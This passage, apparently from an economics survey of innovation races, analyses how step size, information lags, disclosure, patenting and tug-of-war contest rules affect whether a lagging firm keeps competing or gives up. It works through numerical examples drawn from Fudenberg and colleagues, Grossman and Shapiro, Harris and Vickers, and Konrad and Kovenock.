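Once firms can quit, fine steps hurt the follower in two further ways. First, the prize must be larger for two firms to profit. Let $K$ be what a lone firm would spend on average to complete the course, and ignore discounting. If the course is a single random step, a second firm halves the average wait, so the two together spend no more than $K$, and both can profit whenever one can. If the course has many small steps, the two firms take almost the same time to finish, and nearly all of the second firm's work duplicates the first's. For two firms that start together and never quit, the prize has to exceed $1.25K$ with two steps, $1.65K$ with ten and $1.89K$ with a hundred, and this threshold approaches $2K$ as the steps get smaller.

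Fine steps also reduce the lead at which a follower gives up. Suppose that a firm quits when it falls $g$ steps behind, and that having the race to itself is worth $G$. A follower that is $g-1$ steps behind has one chance in $2g$ of turning the contest round completely, so that its rival is the one that falls $g$ behind. The fight lasts for $2g-1$ more steps on average, and each costs the follower $K/2n$. Staying in is worthwhile only if

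$$\frac{G}{2g}\ge(2g-1)\frac{K}{2n},$$

which means that $g$ can be no more than about $\sqrt{nG/2K}$.

If the prize is worth $1.5K$, then $G$ is about $0.5K$ early in the race. On a course of 100 steps, a follower gives up when it is about 5 steps behind, or 5 percent of the course. On a course of 10,000 steps, it gives up when it is about 50 steps behind, or half a percent. These figures are rough because $G$ rises somewhat while the two firms fight. In both cases, the follower gives up when it would still have about a 36 percent chance of winning if neither firm quit.

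As the steps become smaller still, the critical lead shrinks towards zero as a share of the course, and the race approaches epsilon-preemption. This result fits Doraszelski's reading of the earlier literature, that models with predictable steps produce epsilon-preemption and models with random steps produce a milder version of it. But it suggests that randomness in each step isn't enough to protect a follower if there are enough steps, because the luck mostly averages out.

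### Large steps can help the leader too

The leader may also make the next breakthrough. When two equal firms need two steps each, the first success raises one firm's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. If each needs 100 steps, the first success raises that chance to only about 53 percent. Large steps therefore make leads easier to lose but also larger.

The follower still benefits from the extra risk, because it can quit. If the leader gets lucky, the follower can stop spending, but if the follower gets lucky, it may win the whole race. Given a choice, a follower should therefore prefer the more uncertain line of research, as it does in Liu's model. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) finds that the follower in a two-stage race is also more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower can use a standard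 technology, which becomes more expensive the further it falls behind, or a "crazy" one, which has a lower chance of success but costs the same from any position. It switches to the crazy one when the gap is large enough, and a single success then takes it past the leader.

How often real research offers steps that large is an open question. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, the economist Hanson considers it unlikely that one AI team will find a "lump" of progress big enough to jump far ahead of all the others, because studies of innovation in general find that most of the value comes from many small advances. He proposed testing whether AI research is unusually lumpy by checking whether citations to its papers are more unequal than in other fields, and he expected that they would not be. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), however, reports similar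 patterns of punctuated progress in nine settings, one of which covers 385 AI tasks.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a jump in results can come from many small steps in research. A reader of Hanson's post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the largest possible explosion, until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Two teams racing to build such a bomb would take many small steps toward a prize that comes only at the end, which would put the follower in a bad position. A step helps a follower if its timing is very uncertain and it moves a firm much closer to the finish, whether or not outsiders see any result.

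### When the first stage becomes the whole race

A second objection is that the second stage may support only one firm. Whoever makes the preliminary invention then continues alone, and the contest is in effect a one-stage race for a prize of $M$. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that this can overturn their result. If firms can also vary their pace, they may compete so hard for $M$ that none of it is left as profit, and epsilon-preemption then returns at the start of the first stage.

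The original example shows that this need not happen. Its first stage is the whole race in this sense, yet both firms enter, because a prize of 3.5 is enough for two firms to compete when the preliminary invention is a single random step. The second stage determines the prize for winning the first. Whether a follower competes for that prize depends on the first stage's costs and uncertainty.

A government could create the same situation by granting a patent on the preliminary invention, which would force the loser out. Grossman and Shapiro found that this usually raises the two firms' combined profit from that point on, because it removes later competition. But it can also make the firms compete harder in the first stage, and in some of the simulations the extra cost outweighed the later gain.

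Doraszelski objects more broadly that multistage models still treat a race as effectively over once one firm falls behind. In his view, the firms in these models compete intensely for a short time at the start, and the winner then finishes almost undisturbed. He contrasts this with Intel's response in 2000, when the chip designer Transmeta unveiled a compatible processor that used much less power. Intel promised to match it by the middle of 2001 and to retake the lead in 2002 or 2003. A two-stage model can produce that response if the prize is large enough to keep the loser of the first stage in the race, as it plausibly was for Intel. With a smaller prize, the follower can hope to leapfrog only until its rival's first breakthrough.

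## Leapfrogging when rivals cannot see each other's progress

A follower can also take the lead without a lucky breakthrough if the leader notices too late that the follower is catching up. Fudenberg and colleagues study this possibility in their third model, where research is completely predictable and each firm knows everything about its rival except what the rival is doing right now.

### A race with one hidden move

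The first firm to accumulate $N$ units of knowledge, or steps, wins a prize worth $V$. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step at a cost of $c_1$, or sprint, taking two steps at a cost of $c_2$. Sprinting costs more than twice as much as a single step, so a firm with no rival would always take one step at a time. If both firms reach $N$ in the same period, the one with more total knowledge wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance.

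The firms choose their pace at the same time, and each learns the other's choice only at the end of the period. This delay is the information lag. A leader that is one step ahead and takes one step may then find that its rival has taken two and drawn level.

Proposition 3 describes what happens in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, for races that are not too long:

- If the firms are level and near the finish, both sprint. Further out, they randomise.
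- A firm that is one step behind randomises between quitting and sprinting, as long as the finish is near enough. The leader randomises between one step and two.
- A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader carries on at the slow pace.

The last result follows from the one before it. A firm that randomises between quitting and sprinting must expect the same payoff from both. Quitting pays zero, so the expected payoff from being one step behind is also zero. A firm two steps behind can at best be one step behind by the next period, so it has no reason to pay for the attempt.

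Suppose the prize is worth 19, a single step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3. If two firms are level and both sprint to the end, each expects half the prize, or 9.5, minus 3 for every period of sprinting.

| Steps left for each firm | Periods of sprinting | Expected profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

With four steps left, the two firms together spend 12 on work that a lone firm would do for 4. But neither slows down, because it would fall a step behind and its position would become worthless.

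With seven steps left, sprinting all the way would lose money, so each firm sprints with probability 0.80, takes one step with probability 0.12 and otherwise does nothing. Neither expects any profit. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race between equal firms as a burst of research from which a monopolist eventually emerges. In this example, the burst often lasts until the end, because firms that are level with seven steps left stay level all the way about two-thirds of the time.

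### Deriving the probabilities

Now suppose the leader has three steps left and the follower has four. Neither firm does well if its rival can predict its move. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would then have done better by going slowly. If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would go slowly, which would give the follower a reason to stay. If the follower were certain to sprint, the leader would sprint too, and the follower would waste its money.

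In equilibrium, each firm therefore randomises with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Let $p$ be the probability that the leader eases off by taking a single step. A follower that sprints pays 3. If the leader has eased off, both firms have two steps left, which is worth 6.5 to each. Otherwise the follower is still one step behind, which is worth nothing. Sprinting must therefore be worth the same as quitting:

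$$6.5\,p-3=0,\qquad p=\frac{3}{6.5}\approx 0.46.$$

The leader's payoffs depend on whether the follower has quit.

| Leader's choice | Follower quits | Follower sprints |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 5.5 |
| Two steps | 15 | 13 |

If the follower has quit, the leader finishes alone, and its remaining costs are 3 if it goes slowly throughout or 4 if it sprints first. If the follower sprints while the leader takes one step, the leader pays 1 and the two are level, a position worth 6.5. If both sprint, the leader pays 3 and needs one more step while its rival needs two. That position is worth 16 because the leader can guarantee itself the prize with one more sprint.

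Let $q$ be the probability that the follower quits. The leader is indifferent when

$$16q+5.5(1-q)=15q+13(1-q),\qquad q=\frac{7.5}{8.5}\approx 0.88.$$

The follower quits so often because even a small chance that it is sprinting makes easing off risky for the leader. Easing off gains the leader 1 if the follower has quit, but loses it 7.5 if the follower is sprinting.

Leapfrogging is possible here but rare. The follower draws level in this period only about 5 percent of the time and wins the race about 3 percent of the time. The leader expects a profit of 14.8, compared with 16 if it had no rival.

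Fudenberg and colleagues expect the result that a follower's position is always worthless to fail if discovery is uncertain enough and the information lag is long. With an infinite lag, firms never learn about each other's progress and might as well commit to a plan at the start, as in Lee and Wilde's race, where more than one firm can make a profit.

### A shorter lag and a larger prize

Fudenberg and colleagues examine the effect of the lag by halving it and leaving the rest of the race unchanged. In each half-period a firm can now take half a step for 0.5 or a whole step for 1.5. The proposition still applies, but in half-steps, so a firm that is two half-steps behind quits. A one-step lead, which the follower used to contest, now ends the race at once.

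Each further halving of the lag also halves the largest lead a follower will contest, while the distance over which level firms can sprint without expecting a loss stays the same. As the lag approaches zero, any lead at all makes the follower quit, and epsilon-preemption returns. The protection a lag gives a follower is roughly the extra ground the follower can gain by sprinting before the leader finds out. A long lag would therefore do little for a follower that cannot speed up.

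Followers also contest the remaining small leads less often. With the shorter lag, a follower half a step behind a leader that has three steps to go sprints with probability just under 0.05, compared with 0.12 in the original example. The leader now saves less by easing off for one period, so a smaller chance of the follower sprinting is enough to make it indifferent between easing off and not.

A larger prize makes a follower willing to contest a lead earlier in the race, but it doesn't increase the size of the lead the follower will contest. With a prize of 19, a follower one step behind may stay in if the leader has at most five steps left. With a prize of 37, the limit rises to eleven steps. A follower two steps behind quits with either prize.

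Fudenberg and colleagues also write that a larger prize makes both firms work harder and makes leapfrogging more likely. The leader does work harder. When it has three steps left and the follower has four, raising the prize from 19 to 37 reduces the leader's probability of easing off from 0.46 to 0.19. But the paper's own equation implies that the follower becomes more likely to quit, with probability 0.94 instead of 0.88. The leader has more to lose, so again a smaller threat is enough to keep it working hard. The follower's chance of drawing level in that period falls from about 5 percent to 1 percent. Leapfrogging becomes more likely only further from the finish, where the follower would have been certain to quit with the smaller prize.

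### Results that arrive late

In the 1983 model, firms learn late what their rivals have done. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, instead study a race in which everyone sees each investment immediately but learns its result only after a lag. Each of a long series of investors gets one chance to put money into a technology that may not work, and the first success takes the whole prize. A new investor therefore has to worry that somebody has already made the winning investment, though nobody, including the winner, knows it yet.

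With no lag, everyone invests fully until repeated failures make the technology look too unpromising, and then investment stops for good. With a long lag, investment stops and starts. Suppose the technology has an 80 percent chance of being workable, and investing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 40 percent chance that the technology works and nobody has already won. Investors keep entering until there is an even chance that one of the pending attempts will succeed if the technology works. The next investor then faces a chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and anyone after that stays out.

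If all the pending attempts fail, the chance that the technology works drops to about 67 percent. But investing becomes attractive again because no earlier attempt can still succeed. In equilibrium, investors start to return as the first failures come in. If the lag is short, results arrive before enough attempts are pending to deter anyone, and the breaks in investment disappear.

Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets around other stars. A student choosing a topic in the early 1980s had to worry about being beaten by several teams already looking. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began a doctorate with Michel Mayor, years of failure had made success look less likely but had also driven away competitors. Mayor and Queloz found the first such planet in 1995.

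### When a leader gains from showing its lead

Firms also have some control over what their rivals know. They can publish results, demonstrate a prototype, or keep a finished product to themselves, as AI developers do with unreleased models. A leader gains from showing its lead if the follower would then quit or slow down and could not make much use of what it saw.

In the example where the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, the leader would gain slightly by letting the follower watch it sprint. The follower would then quit for certain, and the leader would earn 15 instead of 14.8.

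The gain is larger in the earlier two-stage race with a prize of 5.5, where the preliminary invention is worth 3.5 to the leader if the rival then quits and about 2.72 if the rival never quits. If a rival that hears nothing would carry on, proof of the invention is worth about 0.78 to the leader, provided that it reveals nothing useful. If the proof might take the rival straight into the second stage, where each firm expects 1.75, the leader should still show it as long as the chance of that is below about 44 percent. With a prize above 7, the rival would stay even if it knew about the invention, so the leader would have no reason to show anything.

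Firms in that race can only stay or quit. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, lets firms choose how hard to work, and assumes that a firm can prove it has made the first of two breakthroughs without giving away the technology. A rival that has not made the first breakthrough works less hard when it sees the proof, but one that has works harder, because it learns that the race is close. Revealing also leaves the leader knowing less about its rival than the rival knows about it, since the rival will then keep its own success secret for good.

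Which effect is larger depends on how hard the research is. Kocourek finds numerically that if breakthroughs take a long time, firms reveal them immediately, because the rival is likely to remain discouraged for a while. If the research is easy, firms never reveal their breakthroughs, since the rival will soon catch up anyway. If the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would like the other to reveal first, and they randomise when they reveal.

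A leader can also publish a result to show that it means to continue. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004), the leader has finished the first stage but might abandon the project, and the follower would be more willing to invest if the leader did. Publishing the result shows that the leader is continuing, but it also helps the follower improve its own result.

Suppose results have a quality between 0 and 1, and the follower can make up half of any shortfall by studying the leader's result. Developing the product costs 0.5, and a firm earns 60 percent as much if its rival develops one too. Against an active rival, a firm should then continue only if its quality is at least 0.67. If the leader published a result of 0.7, a follower with a quality of 0.5 would improve to 0.6 and quit. If the leader published 0.9, the follower would improve to 0.7 and stay. This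 is why Gill finds that leaders may publish good results but keep very good ones secret.

In Gill's model, the leader has no reason to publish in two cases. If development is cheap and competition between the finished products is not too strong, the follower will continue regardless of what it learns. If competition is strong and development costs are moderate, the follower already assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so publishing would help the follower without discouraging it any further.

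### When a leader gains from hiding it

A leader may gain from hiding its progress if the follower would respond to learning of it by doing something more effective. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), firms can develop a product with an old technology or first search for a faster one. Suppose development takes five years on average with the old technology, while finding the new one takes two and a half years and developing the product with it takes one more. Searching is then quicker for a firm on its own.

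If the leader has already found the new technology, a follower should stop looking for it. The follower wins about 17 percent of the time if it switches to the old technology and about 14 percent if it keeps searching. By keeping its discovery secret, the leader lets its rival waste time on the search.

Instead of keeping the new technology secret, the leader could patent it and license it for a fee. Kim and Poggi find that, for some technologies, firms prefer secrecy if the prize is large and the law strongly protects prior users. These are firms that can keep using an invention after somebody else has patented it. A large prize makes even a small increase in the chance of winning valuable, and the protection makes it safer not to patent.

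The news may also encourage a follower that is about to give up. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2018) study a two-stage race in which nobody knows whether the first stage is solvable. The first firm to disclose a solution earns a reward, but disclosure also lets the rival start on the second stage. If both have already solved the first stage, they share its reward.

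In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm that solves the first stage early discloses the solution. Its rival would otherwise keep trying for a long time and might well find the solution too, so the firm takes the reward while it can. A firm that solves the stage later keeps the solution secret, because its rival has become pessimistic and will soon quit. After a still later date, a firm that has no solution quits.

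Firms can become pessimistic quickly when a rival's lack of news is informative. Suppose the first stage has an even chance of being solvable, each firm would solve it at a rate of one a year if it were, and both would disclose a solution at once. After a year without news from either firm, the chance that the stage is solvable falls to about 12 percent. A firm working alone would put it at 27 percent after the same year without success.

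Once firms hide solutions, a rival's silence no longer means that it has failed, and each firm has to consider that it may be behind. Song and Zhao find that this fear can make both firms quit too soon. When the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, a single firm can be more likely to finish the project than two competing ones.

Secrecy may also put a leader at risk by changing what followers attempt. Yin and Wang argue that competitors who cannot see the best existing solution must either refine weaker solutions of their own or attempt larger leaps. They tested the effect of disclosure in contests that began closed and later opened up, and concluded that openness can speed up progress at the frontier. A leader that hides its work may therefore slow its followers on average, but it may also push some of them towards the large, uncertain steps that give a follower its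 best chance of overtaking.

### Secrecy and the rush to patent

The finish line is fixed in most of these races, but in practice a firm can often choose between patenting what it has now and improving it first. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models this choice. Each firm's invention improves in secret, at random times and by random amounts, and either firm can end the race by patenting.

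In equilibrium, a firm patents once the value of its invention passes a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. A rival that hasn't patented yet must still be below the threshold, but the longer it has been working, the closer to it the rival is likely to be. Each firm therefore sees a growing risk of losing the patent and becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention.

If progress is public, each firm is prepared to patent a weaker invention because it can see that its rival is prepared to do so, which makes the rival willing to patent an even weaker one. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, races are shorter on average when progress is public. When the loser's payoff doesn't depend on how good the winning invention is, secrecy also brings the firms closer to the outcome that would maximise their joint profit. So a firm with a good but unfinished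 invention has a reason to hide it even if its rival would learn nothing technical from seeing it.

They suggest that industrial espionage may help explain why patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, because leaks make firms hurry. The timing fits, but they accept that changes in patent law and more productive research may also have contributed.

The rush can also harm society. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, fitted a related model to summary statistics from the American seed industry in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research time for society was 43 percent longer than the time firms took, and that the seeds firms patented had only 62 percent of the value they would have had at the optimum. These estimates depend on how quickly a seed improves with further research, which Hopenhayn and Squintani inferred from research times and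 rates of return because they could not observe it.

### Followers that publish

A follower may want to publish its findings for almost the opposite reason, to raise the standard that the leader must meet to get a patent. A patent office compares an application with the prior art, meaning everything already public, and rejects it if the invention is not new enough.

In *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar 2006), firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publication sets back both firms, which prolongs the race and gives the follower a chance to catch up. If the follower needs two more steps and an equally fast leader needs one, the follower has a 25 percent chance of winning. If a publication adds two steps for both firms and neither quits, that chance rises to about 34 percent.

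Publishing prolongs the race and delays the prize for the follower. Accordingly, Bar finds that firms are more likely to publish if they are patient and have a high probability of success. A leader could respond by patenting before its rival can publish, but it might then have to settle for a weaker invention.

Companies do publish to block patents. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, including with most of the industrial firms in Germany's DAX 30 stock index. They found that 70 percent of the companies in their sample used defensive publication, for up to a third of their inventions. These figures include companies that only wanted to stop others from patenting an invention, so they don't measure how often firms publish because they are losing a race.

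## The tug-of-war and how effort depends on the gap

In most of the races discussed so far, firms could only stay or quit, or choose between two or three fixed speeds. When a firm can choose any level of effort, falling behind may make it slow down without quitting. How much it slows down depends on what it would gain by catching up.

The simplest contest for studying this is the tug-of-war, in which only the gap matters. Each time a player succeeds, a shared marker moves one step towards that player's end, and a player wins the prize by bringing the marker all the way there. In a multistage race, by contrast, firms keep the steps they have completed. If two players start level and each has one success, the tug-of-war is back where it began, but in a race to five steps each player now needs only four more. A race to five must end within nine successes, while a tug-of-war could in principle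 go on forever.

The race describes research more literally, since a firm doesn't forget what it knows when its rival succeeds. The tug-of-war fits better when the prize depends on relative position, as when two firms keep improving rival products and the first to get far enough ahead takes the market. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that economists often use the tug-of-war to model long lawsuits and struggles for political control.

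### Why the leader works harder

Harris and Vickers made the tug-of-war their main model in *Racing with Uncertainty*. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes each round as a small Lee and Wilde race. Both players choose a hazard rate and pay for it until one succeeds. The marker then moves, and they choose again.

Let $U_i$ be the value of the contest to a player who is $i$ steps ahead, $x$ its hazard rate, $y$ its rival's, and $c(x)$ its running cost. Without discounting,

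$$U_i=\frac{x\,U_{i+1}+y\,U_{i-1}-c(x)}{x+y},$$

and the best choice of $x$ satisfies

$$c'(x)=U_{i+1}-U_i.$$

A player raises its effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the value the next success would add to its position. If both players have the same costs, the one with more to gain from the next success works harder.

Harris and Vickers proved that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. To see why, suppose a player must get three steps ahead to win, the prize is worth 201 (chosen to give whole numbers), and a hazard rate of $x$ costs $32x^2$ per unit of time.

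| Leader's lead | Value to leader | Value to follower | Leader's hazard rate | Follower's hazard rate | Leader wins next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (level) | 41 | 41 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 step | 105 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 steps | 169 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% |

With a gap of one step, another success would raise the leader's value by 64, from 105 to 169, while drawing level would raise the follower's by only 32, from 9 to 41. The level position is the most expensive, with each player spending 32 per unit of time. A success moves the leader further from that position but moves the follower into it.

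The combined hazard rate falls from 2 when the players are level to 1.5 and then 0.625 as the gap widens. The leader keeps its effort the same until it is two steps ahead, then reduces it.

This is increasing dominance in both senses, since the leader works harder and the gap tends to grow. A player with a one-step lead wins the contest 81 percent of the time here, compared with 67 percent if a fair coin decided each round. Other assumptions about what a follower gains from success can produce action-reaction instead.

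Deng and colleagues prove a similar result for a tug-of-war in which the players' efforts in each round determine their chances of winning it. Every win increases the winner's incentive to win the next round relative to its rival's, so a large enough lead makes victory almost certain, even if the finish is still a long way off. In the numerical case, a player three steps ahead wins about 99.5 percent of the time, whether victory requires a lead of four steps or a hundred. If coin tosses decided the rounds and victory required a lead of a hundred, the same player would have a 51.5 percent chance.

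However, the gap widens more slowly when the lead is two steps than when it is one. The lead's average growth, calculated as the leader's hazard rate minus the follower's, falls from 0.5 steps per unit of time to 0.375. A leader that is almost certain to win can therefore still progress slowly, at least if it doesn't mind waiting.

Effort also concentrates around an even contest in versions where the marker moves continuously. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, allowed the players to differ and defined a "pivot" that replaces the level position. Cao found a similar pattern of effort for a wider class of cost functions. In *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025), spending peaks at a pivot and falls on both sides, and the player nearer victory still spends more than its rival. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, likewise found that laboratory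 subjects made the most effort when tied.

### When firms keep their progress

Harris and Vickers also analysed a two-dimensional race, in which each player's own distance from the finish matters as well as the gap. They could show the same results for this race only under certain conditions.

The two-stage race that Grossman and Shapiro studied shows what can complicate matters. Write $p_{10}$ and $U_{10}$ for the hazard rate and value of a firm that has completed one stage when its rival has completed none, and use the other subscripts in the same way. The leader's value is then

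$$U_{10}=\frac{p_{10}V+p_{01}U_{11}-c(p_{10})}{r+p_{10}+p_{01}}.$$

Grossman and Shapiro solved the race backwards from the state in which both firms are in the final stage, where a firm's position is worth $U_{11}$. When only the leader is in the final stage, it wins the prize $V$ if it succeeds next, and drops to the level position if the follower succeeds first.

Suppose the prize is worth 150, a hazard rate of $p$ costs $50p^2$ a year, and there is no discounting.

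| Position | Hazard rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms in the first stage | 0.54 each | 39 each |
| Leader, in the final stage | 0.57 | 93 |
| Follower, in the first stage | 0.38 | 12 |
| Both firms in the final stage | 1.00 each | 50 each |

The leader works about one and a half times as hard as the follower. If the follower catches up, both firms work much harder. Grossman and Shapiro proved that, in their model, catching up always makes both firms work harder.

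Effort depends on what a firm has to lose as well as on the gap. The leader works slightly harder when it is a stage ahead than it did when the firms were level at the start, even though its rival has slowed down, because it would now lose more if that rival succeeded (43, compared with 27 at the start).

Grossman and Shapiro found that taking the lead can make a firm speed up or slow down. Being closer to the prize encourages it to speed up if it discounts the future, while facing a weaker rival lets it slow down. In the numerical case, the second effect is stronger if each firm must also pay a fixed 10 a year to stay active. Catching up would then be worth 43.7 to the follower, but completing the first stage would cost it at least 44.7 on average, so it quits. The leader's hazard rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 once it is alone. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader speeds up after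 its rival leaves if the discount rate is high enough.

The follower's response is also ambiguous in theory. Its reward for completing the first stage has shrunk, but a faster leader gives it a reason to hurry. Grossman and Shapiro gave an example with two possible speeds in which both firms start slowly and speed up after the first breakthrough. But in their simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its effort.

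Whether the leader should license its first-stage result also depends on how much the firms lose by being level. A licence saves the follower from repeating the work, but it puts both firms straight into the most intense part of the race. In the case without fixed costs, licensing would reduce the firms' joint value from about 105 to 100, so no fee could make both better off. Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing becomes more attractive if the firms are impatient or if the cost of extra effort rises steeply, because a second laboratory is then more useful and the firms compete less intensely in the final stage.

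### When the higher effort always wins

In all these contests, luck gives the follower some chance even if its rival works harder. The follower's problem is starkest in a series of all-pay auctions, where both players pay for their effort and the one that makes more effort always wins.

In a version of a case from *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad 2010), two equal players compete for a prize of 10 in a best-of-three contest. If each has won once, the third round decides the contest. As in the bidding race of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, neither player can then choose a predictable amount. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Spending 4 gives a 40 percent chance of winning 10, so the expected profit is zero, as it is for every other amount in the range. Each player spends 5 on average.

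In the second round, one player has already won once. The follower gets nothing if it loses this round, and if it wins, it reaches a deciding round whose expected value is zero. It therefore has no reason to spend anything, and the leader wins the round and the prize while spending almost nothing.

Winning the first round is therefore worth 10, and losing it is worth nothing. The players compete for it as if it were the whole contest, spending 10 between them on average, and whoever wins it goes on to win the race. Konrad and Kovenock (2006) solved the general version in *Multi-battle contests* and found the same result for equal players, however many wins the race requires.

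Economists call this the discouragement effect. A follower makes less effort because it still has costly fights to win. Konrad points out that the same effect makes the early fight so intense, because the winner expects little resistance afterwards.

Konrad also uses the effect to explain why total effort often falls well short of the value of the prize. In the earlier tug-of-war with a prize of 201, the players spend 119 between them, or 59 percent of the prize, and requiring a larger lead would raise that share to only about 61 percent. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort in their own tug-of-war also stays below a fixed share of the prize, however large the required lead. The best-of-three case is an exception, because the players spend the full 10 on average, all of it at the start.

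The discouragement effect can occur before anyone has won a round if the players value the prize differently. Suppose player A values it at 20 and player B at 10. If B won the first round, A would gain 10 by winning the second, because that would lead to a deciding round worth 20 − 10 = 10 to A. B would also gain 10 by winning the second round. They would then fight on equal terms, even though A needed two more wins and B only one, and the fight would use up B's expected gain. B therefore has no reason to contest the first round, so A wins the whole contest unopposed. Konrad and Kovenock show more generally that fighting is concentrated where the number of wins each player still needs is roughly proportional to its valuation.

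### Prizes for single rounds

A player that gets something for winning a round has a reason to fight even when the overall contest looks lost. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that a firm in a research race might use an intermediate result to cut costs elsewhere in its business.

If each round carries a prize of 2 in addition to the final prize of 10, the deciding round is worth 12 to whoever wins it. The players compete all of that away, so reaching that round is still worth nothing in advance. In the second round, the leader stands to gain 12 and the follower 2.

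In an all-pay auction with unequal stakes, neither player spends more than the smaller stake. The leader therefore spends a random amount between 0 and 2. The follower spends nothing five times out of six, and otherwise also spends a random amount between 0 and 2. When both spend, each is equally likely to win, so the follower wins the round with probability

$$\frac16\times\frac12=\frac{1}{12}.$$

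For a final prize of $Z$ and a round prize of $\Delta$, the general formula is $\Delta/[2(Z+\Delta)]$, which approaches one half as the round prize grows relative to the final one.

In a longer race, the follower's chance of winning the next round can be higher when it is further behind. Suppose the first to win three rounds takes the final prize, and the score is 2–0. If the leader loses the next round, it will still be one ahead, which is worth the full 10 to it. Neither player's prospects for the final prize depend on the next round, so both compete only for the round prize of 2, and each wins half the time. Effort therefore doesn't always fall as the gap widens. Expected effort in a round is 12 when the players are level, 1.17 when the gap is one win, and 2 when it is two.

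Konrad and Kovenock conclude that even a large lead does not fully discourage the other player, and that a follower far behind has a considerable chance of catching up. The first claim holds for any positive round prize, but the second depends on how large the round prizes are. From 2–0 down, the follower must win one round at even odds and another with a one-in-twelve chance to draw level, so it succeeds about 4 percent of the time. If each round were worth as much as the final prize, its chance of drawing level would be 12.5 percent.

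### Luck within a round

Luck weakens the discouragement effect because the follower may win a round with little effort. It also makes the deciding round worth reaching, since the players' efforts there no longer use up the prize's whole value. Konrad illustrates this with a lottery in which a player's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total effort.

With a prize of 10 and no round prizes, each player spends 2.5 in the deciding round and expects a profit of 2.5. In the second round, the follower therefore has 2.5 to gain, while the leader has 7.5 to gain, the prize minus the expected profit from a deciding round. The leader spends about 1.4 and the follower about 0.5, so the follower wins the round a quarter of the time.

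| Rules of a best-of-three contest | Loser of the first round wins the second | Loser of the first round wins the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Higher effort always wins | 0% | 0% |
| Higher effort always wins, with a prize of 2 per round | 8% | 4% |
| Chance of winning equals share of effort | 25% | 12.5% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% |

Under the lottery rules, the follower's chance of winning is half what it would be in a coin-toss contest, even though the two players are equally able. So a modest lead can be quite secure even in a noisy contest, and a forecast that treated successes as independent of the score would overestimate the follower's chance.

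### Tipping states and discounting

Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, apply the all-pay rule to the tug-of-war and find that the players fight in at most two neighbouring positions, which they call tipping states. Everywhere else, one player gives up and the other moves the marker to its own end unopposed. Equal players who start level fight only at the level position.

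Two tipping states appear when the players differ. Suppose a player must get three steps ahead to win, A values the prize at 12 and B at 10, and a payoff loses 10 percent of its value for each round of delay. The players fight when they are level and when A is one step behind. When they are level, B has only a 6 percent chance of winning the round. If B wins, A keeps fighting and has a 43 percent chance of winning the next round, which would bring them level again. If B wins that round too, A gives up.

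Discounting makes it an advantage to be close to the finish. Once B is a step ahead, it is two rounds from its prize while A is four rounds from its own, which makes up for B's lower valuation. If a round's delay reduces a prize's value by only 1 percent, being closer is much less of an advantage. A then wins unopposed from every position except the one where losing one more round would end the contest, and even there it wins the round 57 percent of the time.

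Impatience therefore gives a weaker player a chance to defend a lead. But when two equal players start level, the loser of the first round gives up at any discount rate.

The chance to move ahead with a single success would help that follower. Suppose the two players are equal and fairly patient, but the course has no middle position, so one of them is always slightly ahead. The follower then wins the next round about a quarter of the time, because taking the lead is worth nearly half the prize, whereas drawing level in the ordinary contest is worth nothing. The prospect of overtaking keeps the follower trying, much as it keeps followers in the race in leapfrogging models.

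Deng and colleagues extend this idea to a contest in which the prize goes to the first player to win a given number of rounds in a row. A single win by the follower ends the leader's run and puts the follower ahead. If the required run is long enough, a player that has won the last five rounds has only about an even chance of winning the contest, and the two players together spend nearly the full value of the prize. Leads are also fragile in a tug-of-war that sometimes resets at random.

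They attribute lasting discouragement to exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins matters, not their order. An early win then counts for as long as the contest lasts. They expect leads to be more temporary in some settings, including competition over emerging technologies. That seems plausible where a new method makes earlier work obsolete, but much less so where the leader's knowledge carries over to the new method.

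### Discouragement and epsilon-preemption

In the best-of-three contest, a follower stops trying after losing one round because drawing level is worth nothing to it, even though it could do so just by outspending a leader that is hardly trying. A follower also gives up under epsilon-preemption, but in Proposition 1 of Fudenberg and colleagues it leaves because it can't catch up and the prize can't pay for two firms. The natural monopoly condition plays no part in the best-of-three contest, since a player can stay in without spending anything.

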